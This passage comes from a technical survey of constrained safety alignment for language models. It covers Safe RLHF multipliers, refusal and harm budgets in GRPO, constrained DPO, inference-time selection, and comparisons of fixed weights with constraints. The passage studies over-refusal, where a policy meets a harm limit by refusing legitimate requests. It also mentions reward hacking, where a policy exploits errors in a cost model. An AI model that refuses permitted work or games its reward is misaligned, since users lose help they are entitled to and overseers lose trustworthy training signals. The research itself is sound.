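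None of these results isolates the effect of the fixed penalty, because the cost model changed at the same time. One measurement also seems inconsistent with other work. Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, whereas in tests by Peng and colleagues it rated about 91 per cent as safe. The prompts differed, but the gap is large enough that the two teams may also have used different thresholds or different versions of the cost model.

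### Keeping the multiplier from oscillating

In Safe RLHF, the policy and the multiplier each react to where the other was a step earlier, so both can overshoot. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simplified problem. Let x be the policy's distance from its ideal value and y the multiplier's, and let each step change them as follows:

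new x = x + α · y, and new y = y − α · x

The solution is x = y = 0, but every step multiplies the distance of (x, y) from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the pair circles the solution and ends up about 64 per cent further away after 100 steps. The average over all the steps can still come close to the solution, but this helps a developer little, because the deployed model is the last version and not an average of all versions.

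The optimistic primal-dual method corrects each step with a prediction of the next one. In the version that Li and colleagues used for language models, the multiplier responds to this signal:

corrected signal = 2 · (current excess cost) − (previous excess cost)

If the policy was 3 points over the limit in the last step and is 2 points over now, the corrected signal is 1. The multiplier still rises, but less, because the violation is shrinking. If the violation has grown from 2 points to 3, the signal is 4 and the multiplier rises faster.

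Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the distance of both the policy and the multiplier from the best solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof requires a KL penalty, scores with a finite range, a starting model that gives every response at least some minimum probability, and the existence of a policy that meets the limits with room to spare. The strongest form of the result applies to a policy that can assign any probability to any response. A neural network can't represent every such policy and learns from noisy samples, so the method converges only to a region around the solution. The size of that region depends partly on the minimum probability, which is extremely small when responses are long, so the guarantee could be weak in practice.

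Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. They set the multiplier's step size to 0.5, whereas Safe RLHF had used 0.01 and later 0.04. At this step size, the optimistic method met the limit and the standard one became less safe. The optimistic version also had higher average scores for both helpfulness and safety when tested afterwards. Li and colleagues chose the large step size to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment shows that the correction works even with poor settings, but not that it is better than Safe RLHF with well-chosen ones.

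### Separate budgets for harm and refusal

If harm is the only thing limited, a policy can meet the limit by refusing too much. The helpfulness score discourages refusals, but the developer can't tell in advance how many will remain. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) set a second limit, on refusals. The experiments used GRPO to train vision-language models, which answer questions about images and text.

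GRPO can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. On a harmful prompt, Han's reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. The penalty subtracts another λ · p, which makes the total 1 − (1 + λ) · p. Raising λ from 0 to 4 multiplies both the differences between the responses' rewards and their standard deviation by five. After the division, the differences are the same as they were at λ = 0, so the multiplier has no effect on how the policy treats that prompt.

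Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse the general case in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When a reward and several penalties share one standard deviation, changing the multiplier for one penalty also changes the effective weight of all the others. Like GDPO, their method standardises each part separately before weighting it, but it uses the multipliers as weights. They acknowledge that this no longer optimises exactly the original constrained objective. In a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, the method kept more closely to the limits without reducing performance. None of these tests involved a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

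Han's two limits are rates:

maximise: average reward, subject to: rate of harmful help on harmful prompts ≤ 10%, and rate of refusal on benign prompts ≤ 10%

Each limit has its own multiplier. Each prompt in the dataset is labeled harmful or benign. On benign prompts, the reward gives usefulness a weight of 0.65 and not refusing a weight of 0.35. On harmful prompts, it depends only on avoiding harmful help. If the dataset labeled the keyless-entry question harmful, a bare refusal and a safe partial answer would earn about the same reward. The refusal budget protects legitimate requests but doesn't improve the replies to harmful ones.

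Han's main finding is that a scorer, a model that estimates the probabilities of harmful help and refusal, can rank responses well while its average estimate is far from the true rate. GRPO requires a correct ranking to compare the responses in a group, but updating a multiplier requires a correct average. Researchers usually test scorers on ranking.

Let b be the scorer's average minus the true rate. If the multiplier settles at a value between zero and its maximum, the scorer's average must equal the budget, so:

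true rate = budget − b

Han used an open model with 4 billion parameters as the scorer. It ranked harmful responses well, but its average refusal probability on held-out benign examples was 0.18, when the true rate was 0.02. With this bias of b = 0.16, a refusal budget of 0.10 corresponded to a true refusal rate of −0.06, which no policy can reach. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, even though it already refused very few benign requests. This made the harm budget harder to meet. An error in the other direction can make a limit ineffective. If a scorer understates harm by 0.10, a budget of 0.10 permits a true rate of 0.20.

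A correction fitted to labelled examples fixes this by converting the scorer's estimates into realistic rates. About 200 labels per question reduced the error to roughly 0.01. Han applied the correction only to the penalties and the multiplier updates. The correction is a step function, so it gives many slightly different responses the same value. Using it in the main reward would have erased differences that GRPO relies on.

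The following results are averages over three training runs of a 2-billion-parameter model. The rate of harmful answers is measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts, and the refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts that look risky.

| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budgets | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

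The corrected budgets nearly halved the rate of harmful answers. The refusal rate rose by about three percentage points, well within the budget. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in images, which the model hadn't seen in training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 28.9 to 12.8 per cent.

A harm budget applies to the rate of harmful answers on the training prompts, and the rate on other prompts can differ. In a version of the method with corrected scores, budgets of 20, 10 and 5 per cent led to harmful answers on 12.0, 7.6 and 6.5 per cent of the test prompts, so the model exceeded the strictest budget. Han compared his method with standard GRPO but not with Safe RLHF. The same judge model supplied the labels for both the correction and the test results, but when he fitted the correction to another judge's labels, the rate of harmful answers was only slightly higher.

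The same analysis applies to any method with a multiplier. If Safe RLHF's cost model understated the average cost by 2 points, a limit of zero would in effect be a limit of 2. Researchers usually report a cost model's accuracy on rankings and on individual labels, but these figures wouldn't reveal this error.

### Constraints without reinforcement learning

PPO with a reward model, a cost model and a multiplier is expensive to run. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid it by extending DPO, the method that Meta had chosen over PPO for Llama 3. They rely on a known result about the KL penalty. For a fixed λ, the best policy π has an explicit formula:

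π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp((h − λ · c) / β)

The best policy therefore takes the starting model's probabilities and raises them for responses with a high combined score. DPO can train a model towards this policy if the preferences in its data follow the combined score. Liu and colleagues calculate h − λ · c for both responses in every pair and use these scores to relabel the pairs. In the keyless-entry example, the full harmful answer A beats the safe partial answer C by 0.90 to 0.60 when λ = 0. When λ = 1, C beats A by 0.90 to 0.45, so relabelling would usually make C the preferred response.

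After training on the relabelled pairs, the method estimates the policy's average cost, adjusts λ and repeats. It still needs a reward model and a cost model, and every new value of λ requires another round of DPO.

They applied it to Llama 2-7B and used Safe RLHF's scoring method on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, with a limit of zero on the average cost. The standard deviations measure how much costs varied across individual responses.

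| Model | Average helpfulness score | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best setting because it gives the highest helpfulness score within the limit. But its costs average −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, almost half of the responses have a cost above zero and so count as unsafe, compared with about a fifth for λ = 1 and an eighth for Beaver-v1. The helpfulness advantage over Beaver-v1 is also uncertain, because Beaver-v1 started from the older and weaker Alpaca-7B.

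Peng and colleagues also tested SACPO, another method based on DPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. Its results depended heavily on the starting model. With Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 rated 59.5 per cent of its responses safe, more than for Safe RLHF. With Llama 3.2-3B, the figure was 25.0 per cent, hardly better than before training, and the average cost, 4.12, stayed above the limit.

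Another method applies the constraint while the model writes, leaving the model itself unchanged. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the formula for the best policy to find λ before any user asks a question. The model writes several responses to each of a small set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. For any λ, the formula then gives the average cost the best policy would have. This average never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the limit.

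For the keyless-entry prompt, suppose the starting model gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time and β is 0.1:

| λ | Average cost of the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | −0.25 |

With a limit of zero, the search would settle at λ = 0.503. For each user question, the model writes several candidates, and the system shows the one with the highest h − λ · c. Sparrow chose replies similarly, but its developers set the balance between preference and rules by hand. With this method, a developer can change the limit and recalculate λ without retraining anything.

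Choosing the highest-scoring candidate isn't quite the same as sampling from the best policy. At λ = 0.503, that policy gives C and D about 40 per cent of the time each, and its average cost is zero. If the candidates include all four responses, choosing the highest score always gives C, which leads by about 0.001, and the average cost is −0.30. A slightly lower λ would always give D, with an average cost of 0.10. A developer would therefore have to measure the average cost with the number of candidates used in practice.

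Chittepu and colleagues also apply λ to methods that adjust each word choice as the model writes. They describe this as a heuristic, because scoring an unfinished response correctly would require considering every way it could continue. In their experiments, choosing among complete responses worked best of the methods that leave the model unchanged, and it came close to DPO-style methods that retrain it. However, the system has to write and score several responses to every question. λ may also be wrong for users' questions that differ from the calibration prompts.

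## Fixed weight or constraint: the mathematics and the direct tests

Under ideal conditions, a weighted sum of helpfulness and cost produces the same policy as a limit on average cost. Yet when the Peking University team compared its constraint with seven fixed weights, the constraint did better than all of them. Both findings can be true because real training is far from ideal, and the team's test changed other things besides whether the weight could change during training.

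### Two problems with one solution

Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy with an average cost of at most b, and uses a KL penalty of strength β:

maximise: average of h − β · KL, subject to: average of c ≤ b

For a given multiplier λ, this becomes:

maximise: average of h − λ · (c − b) − β · KL

The term λ · b is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. Without it, the objective is the weighted sum h − λ · c with a KL penalty, and the best policy is:

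π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp((h − λ · c) / β)

The limit b doesn't appear in this formula and matters only because it determines the right λ. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove that such a λ exists whenever at least one policy is strictly within the limit, and that the formula then gives the only solution to the constrained problem. They state the result for a minimum on a second reward, which is the same as a maximum on cost with the sign reversed. A developer who knew this λ in advance could use it as a fixed weight and get the same policy, but Huang and colleagues point out that an arbitrary fixed weight doesn't necessarily solve the constrained problem.

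The opposite direction, from a weight to a limit, needs fewer assumptions, as a proof in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) shows. The proof sets the limit to the average cost of the best policy for any fixed positive weight. If another policy within this limit scored higher on the rest of the objective, it would also have a higher weighted sum, so the first policy would not have been the best. Every fixed positive weight therefore implies a limit, even if nobody calculates it.

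Latham and Moharrami also derive how the average cost responds to the weight:

change in average cost per unit of λ = −(1/β) · (variance of c within each prompt, averaged over prompts)

A variance can't be negative, so a higher weight never raises the average cost of the best policy. In the keyless-entry example with β = 0.1, meeting a limit of zero took λ = 0.503. The variance near that point is about 0.08, so raising λ by 0.01 lowers the average cost by about 0.008. Training on h − 0.503 · c from the start would give the same policy as imposing the limit.

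The formula also lets a developer train for helpfulness and safety one after the other. Since exp((h − λ · c) / β) is the product of exp(h / β) and exp(−λ · c / β), training first for helpfulness and then for safety produces the same policy as training for both at once. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced SACPO, proves this for the correct λ. Peng and colleagues found that SACPO's results depended heavily on the starting model, so actual training does not always match the theory.

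The proofs assume that training finds the exact best policy, that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, and that the prompts and scoring models stay fixed. Latham and Moharrami describe exact calculation as a substantial assumption for unrestricted text generation. Their guarantee applies only to the average over a fixed distribution of prompts, not to individual prompts or responses, or to new kinds of prompts.

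They tested the mathematics in a setting small enough to calculate, this time with safety as the objective and a floor on helpfulness. They used about 74,000 training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with two responses, so a policy only had to set the probability of each response. The policy had to achieve at least 70 per cent of the available gain in estimated helpfulness. After 1,000 steps, they averaged the weight λ over the run and used that average for the final policy. Its helpfulness score was −0.6479 on the training data, just below the floor of −0.6473, and −0.6287 on about 7,000 test examples. The average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. One fixed weight was therefore enough to enforce the floor almost exactly. Both scores came from simple models of the annotators' preferences, so the experiment is weak evidence about actual safety.

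### A tie in the four-response example

The KL penalty does some of the work in the equivalence. Without it, the right weight may not identify a single policy. With c = 0.5 − s and a weight of 0.5, the keyless-entry responses have these scores:

| Response | h | c | h − 0.5 · c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| B: bare refusal | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.325 |
| C: safe partial answer | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
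| D: borderline answer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

C and D have the same weighted sum, so every mixture of them scores equally well. Always giving D is one of these mixtures, but its average cost of 0.10 exceeds a limit of zero. The constrained solution is the most helpful mixture within the limit, which gives D three quarters of the time and C one quarter.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an even smaller example. An agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 1, and may take the second at most three quarters of the time. With the correct multiplier of 1, both penalised rewards are 0, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit.

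A KL penalty breaks such ties, but a weak one leaves the policy very sensitive to the weight. The table shows the best policy for the keyless-entry prompt when β is 0.01 and the starting model again gives all four responses equally often:

| Weight λ | Share of D | Average cost | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 0.473 | 75% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 50% | −0.10 | 0.70 |
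| 0.55 | 12% | −0.25 | 0.62 |

Someone tuning the weight by hand in steps of 0.05 would miss the limit on one side or the other. Tuning is easier in real training, because thousands of prompts have their ties at different weights and the average cost changes more gradually.

### A price or a limit

With a fixed weight, a developer chooses how much helpfulness to give up to lower the harm score by one point. With a constraint, the developer sets the highest average harm score they will accept, and the weight is found during training. Both methods have the same best policy if the weight and the limit match, but a matching weight and limit stop matching when the scores or the prompts change.

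Suppose the team retrains its helpfulness model and all the scores come out twice as large. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the full harmful answer scores 1.575, ahead of the borderline answer at 1.55 and the safe partial answer at 1.35. The team would have to notice the change and double the weight. Under a constraint, λ would settle at 1 instead of 0.5, and the policy would still be the mixture of C and D.

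A shift in the costs has the opposite effect. If a new cost model adds 0.2 to the cost of every response, a weighted sum ranks the responses as before. But a limit of zero becomes as strict as a limit of −0.2 used to be, and the share of D falls from 75 to 25 per cent. Rankings alone can't reveal such a shift. Latham and Moharrami note that requiring a minimum improvement over the starting model avoids the problem, because the unknown shift cancels out. But a model that starts out very unsafe could meet this requirement and still be unsafe.

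The mix of prompts also matters more under a constraint, because safe answers to harmless prompts can offset unsafe answers to risky ones. With a fixed weight of 1, adding harmless prompts would not change the best response to the keyless-entry prompt from C, because the best response to a prompt depends only on that prompt's scores. If the training prompts became more dangerous, the average cost would rise under a fixed weight. Under a constraint, λ would rise and make the policy more cautious on every prompt, including those that hadn't changed.

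These adjustments happen only during training. Once the developer releases the model, λ has no further effect.

### Why a product or a switch is not a weighted sum

OpenAI's product and Meta's switch also give each response one reward, but no fixed weight on the original scores reproduces them. Consider three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | h | s | h · s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
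| Bold | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Timid | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The product ranks the balanced response first. The weighted sum h + w · s ranks it above the bold response only if w is above 1.33, and above the timid response only if w is below 0.75, so no weight ranks it first.

A limit on average safety can't make the balanced response the best choice either. A policy that alternates between the bold and timid responses averages 0.55 on both scores, while the balanced response scores 0.50 on both. With a minimum average safety of 0.50, the best policy gives the bold response 57 per cent of the time and reaches an average helpfulness of 0.60. The product is calculated separately for each response, so mixing the two gains nothing. That is an advantage if a safety score of 0.20 means serious harm, because an extra refusal to one user doesn't undo the harm of a dangerous answer to another.

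Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log h and log s, rather than of h and s, so the rate of exchange between helpfulness and safety varies. Near the safe partial answer C, a small gain in safety offsets a loss of helpfulness 0.75 times as large, and near the borderline answer D it offsets a loss twice as large.

No weighted sum matches the switch's ranking, even on the original four responses. On an untagged prompt, the switch ranks them D, C, B, A. Ranking D ahead of C requires w below 0.5, but ranking the bare refusal B ahead of the harmful answer A requires w above 0.89. On tagged prompts, the switch ranks B ahead of C, which requires an even larger w, above 3.33.

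The equivalence also fails for constraints on anything other than an average. Chittepu and colleagues describe a 2026 method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only its mean. Two policies with the same average cost can then differ in whether they are acceptable, but a single weight on cost penalizes them equally.

### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

In the most direct published test on chat safety, Dai and colleagues compared a constraint with a fixed weight. They replaced the adaptive multiplier with a constant ν, so that training maximised h − ν · c, and tested values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

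As expected, training with the fixed weight ν at 0.01 or 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and training with ν at 5, 10 or 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues credit Safe RLHF's multiplier, which changes during training and which they say avoids pushing either aim too far.

The win rates appear only in a plot, without a table or a measure of uncertainty. In theory, fixed-weight training and Safe RLHF should reach the same policies, so the result needs an explanation.

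### Reconciling the test with the mathematics

The coarse grid explains part of the result, since seven weights between 0.01 and 100 are unlikely to include the one that exactly matches Safe RLHF's limit. But the grid is fairly fine between 0.5 and 2, where the balance shifts from one aim to the other, so a slightly wrong weight seems unlikely to explain why the fixed-weight runs did worse on both. To score better on both aims than the exact best policy for a fixed weight, a policy must move further from the starting model. If Safe RLHF really scored better on both, either it had moved further from Alpaca-7B or the fixed-weight runs had fallen short of their best policies.

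Unfinished training is a likely cause. The equivalence describes where training ends if it runs to completion, but the published curve for the first round of Safe RLHF covers only about 300 steps. In such a short run, the result also depends on the path training takes. A multiplier that rises early can move the policy quickly away from harmful answers, then fall and leave the remaining steps for helpfulness, whereas a fixed weight applies the same trade-off throughout.

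In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the researchers first trained a model with a fixed λ of 2 and then let λ adapt. It rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell afterwards. The adaptive phase took 20 steps with 16 examples each, less than an hour of training, and the paper reports that it improved performance. An adaptive multiplier can thus refine a rough guess with little extra training, whereas a grid search needs a complete training run for every weight. Setting the limit still takes judgement. The researchers chose 1.495 because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and picking a limit by trial and error is much like picking a weight that way.

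The KL penalty may also have differed between the runs. Safe RLHF includes the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost, so the penalty becomes stronger relative to h − λ · c as λ rises. At λ = 4, it is two and a half times as strong as at λ = 1. Dai and colleagues describe no matching adjustment for the fixed weights. If they made none, the penalty did little to keep the model trained with ν = 100 close to Alpaca-7B, and that model could easily have learned to exploit errors in the cost model.

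Finally, training maximised average scores from the reward and cost models, while GPT-4 judged which response was better. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a policy with a higher average score will win more of GPT-4's comparisons. It can win fewer, either because it does very well on a few prompts or because the scoring models are wrong.

A fairer test would freeze λ at its final value in Safe RLHF, keep the same KL penalty, train again from Alpaca-7B, and repeat both runs several times. If the frozen weight did equally well, the constraint would be useful for finding the weight. If it did worse, varying the weight during training would itself help. Dai and colleagues don't report such a run.

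Pandit and colleagues come closer in one respect, because they compared a moving weight with a constant one using the same reward and cost models. Their moving λ stayed between 3 and 10, and the constant one was 30. The cost model judged that nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts became safe with the moving weight. All of them became safe with the constant weight, but many responses also became much less helpful. The constant weight was at least three times as large as the moving one, so the difference may come from its size rather than from its being constant.

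Pandit and colleagues apply their penalty only while the policy is over its limit, so in theory, once the weight is large enough, increasing it further shouldn't change the best policy. But a larger weight made the trained policy less helpful, and they report that it suppressed borderline responses that were safe and potentially useful. PPO had apparently not found the best policy.

### Different labels and different safety models

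An ablation in *BeaverTails* changed other parts of the method. Ji and colleagues trained five policies from Alpaca-7B and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Training run | Source of the safety signal | Lagrange multiplier | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Cost model trained on safety labels and rankings | Yes | 85.57% | 82.57% |
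| Classifiers, maximum | Highest of 14 harm probabilities | Yes | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Classifiers, mean | Average of 14 harm probabilities | Yes | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO, single ranking | One ranking for helpfulness and harmlessness together | No | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| PPO, Anthropic's data | Public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | No | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The classifier runs best isolate the effect of the safety model, because they kept the multiplier and replaced only the cost. Each of the 14 classifiers estimated the probability that a response fell into one of the team's harm categories. Ji and colleagues took this idea from Sparrow. Using the highest probability as the cost lowered the harmlessness win rate by 18 points compared with Safe RLHF, and using the average lowered it by more than 23.

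Averaging dilutes a clear violation, as it did with Sparrow's 23 rules. A response with a probability of 0.98 in one category and 0.01 in the other 13 averages only 0.08, so it counts as less harmful than a response with 0.20 in every category. Ji and colleagues suggest that the result was also poor because the number of categories a response falls into doesn't indicate how harmful it is. An insult may count as hate speech, discrimination and unethical behaviour, while a far more dangerous answer may fit only one category.

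Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but still did much worse than the cost model. A classifier learns to separate safe answers from unsafe ones but, unlike a model trained on rankings, gets no direct training on which of two unsafe answers is worse. If it gives both a vague crime plan and a complete one a probability of 0.99, the policy gains nothing by moving from the complete plan to the vague one. The scale of the classifier's scores may also have caused trouble. The constraint in *BeaverTails* has a limit of zero, and an average of probabilities can't fall below zero. If the classifier runs kept that limit, the multiplier would have kept rising throughout training.

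Dai and colleagues ran a similar test, using one safety classifier's raw output, which can be negative, as the cost. Again, this improved harmlessness significantly less than the full cost model did. The two papers come from the same team and use the same data and starting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Pandit and colleagues had more success with a cost model trained only to classify, but they also changed the penalty and the training data. The quality of a classifier's training data may matter more than whether the classifier also learns from rankings.

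With a poor safety signal, the constraint didn't guarantee better safety than unconstrained training. Both classifier runs won fewer harmlessness comparisons than ordinary PPO with a single ranking, which had no constraint. In this experiment, the choice of safety model affected harmlessness more than the switch from single-ranking PPO to Safe RLHF, which improved it by 14 points.

That 14-point difference can't be credited to the constraint, because the single-ranking run also used different labels and had no separate cost model. The run on Anthropic's data is even harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues observed that the resulting models often refused or gave too little detail. They attribute this to the data, which consists of multi-turn conversations in which many messages have little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness.

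### Separate rankings against a single ranking

Dai and colleagues looked at the labels more closely. They took the responses from the first round of Safe RLHF and had annotators rank them again, this time with one overall preference. Annotators agreed with one another less often than when they had ranked the two qualities separately:

| Ranking | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.00% |
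| Safety only | 66.53% |
| One overall preference | 61.65% |

Random choices would already give 50 per cent agreement, so the differences are larger than they look. If annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, these figures mean that each one picks the better response about 81, 79 and 74 per cent of the time. The researchers also approved fewer of the overall rankings in quality checks, with the approval rate falling from at least 90 per cent to below 80.

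With separate questions, annotators don't have to decide how much safety is worth, so the higher agreement is plausible. But the advantage is less certain than it looks from the table. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, annotators who ranked the two qualities separately agreed in only 62.39 per cent of cases on helpfulness and 60.91 per cent on harmlessness, about the same as for the single ranking here. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the datasets contain different responses and pairs of similar quality are harder to rank. Still, asking separate questions doesn't ensure high agreement.

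The team then trained a policy with ordinary PPO on the single rankings. The policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved significantly less than with Safe RLHF. As in *BeaverTails*, this comparison changes the labels, the scoring models and the weighting method all at once.

The fixed-weight runs used separate reward and cost models but no adaptive weight. Comparing them with the single-ranking run would show the effect of scoring the two qualities separately, and comparing them with Safe RLHF would show the effect of adapting the weight. Dai and colleagues discuss only the second comparison. Their evidence is therefore fairly strong that the kind of cost model matters, weaker that the adaptive weight does, and weakest on how much separate labels improve the final policy, as opposed to agreement among annotators.

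### Comparisons by other teams

No one appears to have independently replicated the seven-weight test, or to have published an experiment that trains the same chat model on the same safety data with a switch, a fitted sum, a product and a constraint. Later papers often include Safe RLHF as a baseline, but they compare it with methods that differ from it in several ways. For instance, *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares it with BFPO, which trains directly on preference pairs and adjusts them with a yes-or-no safety label.

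Two papers hold more of the set-up constant. *GD²PO* (2026) trains two models on separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness and compares GRPO, GDPO and two new variants. The best variant had a higher overall score than the other methods on both models, and in most settings both rewards improved together or stayed competitive. These methods differ in how they handle conflicts between the rewards, and none of them sets a limit on harm. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from Safe RLHF-V, the version of Safe RLHF for images and text. It keeps the data, reward model, cost model and almost all the training settings, but replaces the Lagrangian combination with a rule that gives safety priority over helpfulness. This comparison isolates the combining rule, unlike the one between Safe RLHF and single-ranking PPO, but it doesn't include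 a fixed weight or a product.

The closest experiment to a full comparison concerns driving. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path and tried a product, weighted sums and constraints on the same scenes. The benchmark's own score is a product that multiplies a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities by four safety checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each check is either 0 or 1, so a single violation reduces the scene's score to zero.

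With constraints, the objective was the average of progress and comfort, and the model had to pass each of three safety checks 99 per cent of the time. The weighted sums used either equal weights for all four parts or weights based on the starting model's weaknesses, with 0.8 on staying on the road. The table gives the benchmark score, out of a maximum of 1. The weighted sums and the constrained GRPO run standardise the parts before combining them.

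| Training signal | Algorithm | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Product | GRPO | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Product | PPO | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | GRPO | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Weighted sum, chosen weights | GRPO | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraint | GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constraint | PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Only the constraints improved on the starting model. The product did worse, even though the test measured that same product. Girgis and colleagues explain that the learning signal collapses when any check fails. If every path in a group breaks a rule, they all get zero, so GRPO treats a near miss the same as a crash. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 is less prone to this problem because its safety score has intermediate values for minor violations and fine-tuning had already taught the model to write safe responses.

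The weighted sums failed in a different way. With equal weights, the share of real scenes in which the car stayed on the road fell from 79 to 66 per cent, while the progress score rose from 0.84 to 0.95. With constrained GRPO, the share rose to 93 per cent and the progress score fell to 0.80. A heavier weight on safety might have achieved something similar, but the researchers tried only two sets of weights. During the constrained runs, the multiplier for staying on the road was near its maximum early on, and the one for collisions rose sharply after about 2,500 steps. The researchers didn't retrain the model with the multipliers fixed at their final values, so their experiment leaves open the same question as the seven-weight test.

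Their mathematics task allows a slightly better comparison between a sum and a constraint. The models earned reward for short answers to school-level problems, and the constraints required the answers to be correct and properly formatted. The comparison method was GDPO, which standardises the rewards and adds them together.

| Model size | GDPO: correct | GDPO: length in tokens | Constraint: correct | Constraint: length in tokens |
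|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

At the largest size, the constrained model was more accurate but wrote answers twice as long, so the two methods may have reached different trade-offs between accuracy and length. At the smallest size, the constrained model was 8 points more accurate with answers of almost the same length. A different trade-off doesn't explain that gap, which suggests that the constraint improved training itself and not only the choice of weight.

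*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests a theoretical reason why fixed weights can do badly under GRPO. It analyses a small mathematical model in which a main reward and an auxiliary reward can favour different actions. No single weight on the auxiliary reward kept training directed towards the intended action under all the conditions considered, and under some of them even a very small weight was too large. A gating rule, which is more like Meta's switch than a sum, led to the intended action from every starting point. The model involves no language or safety data, but the result suggests that a comparison on chat safety should include a switch as well as a constraint.
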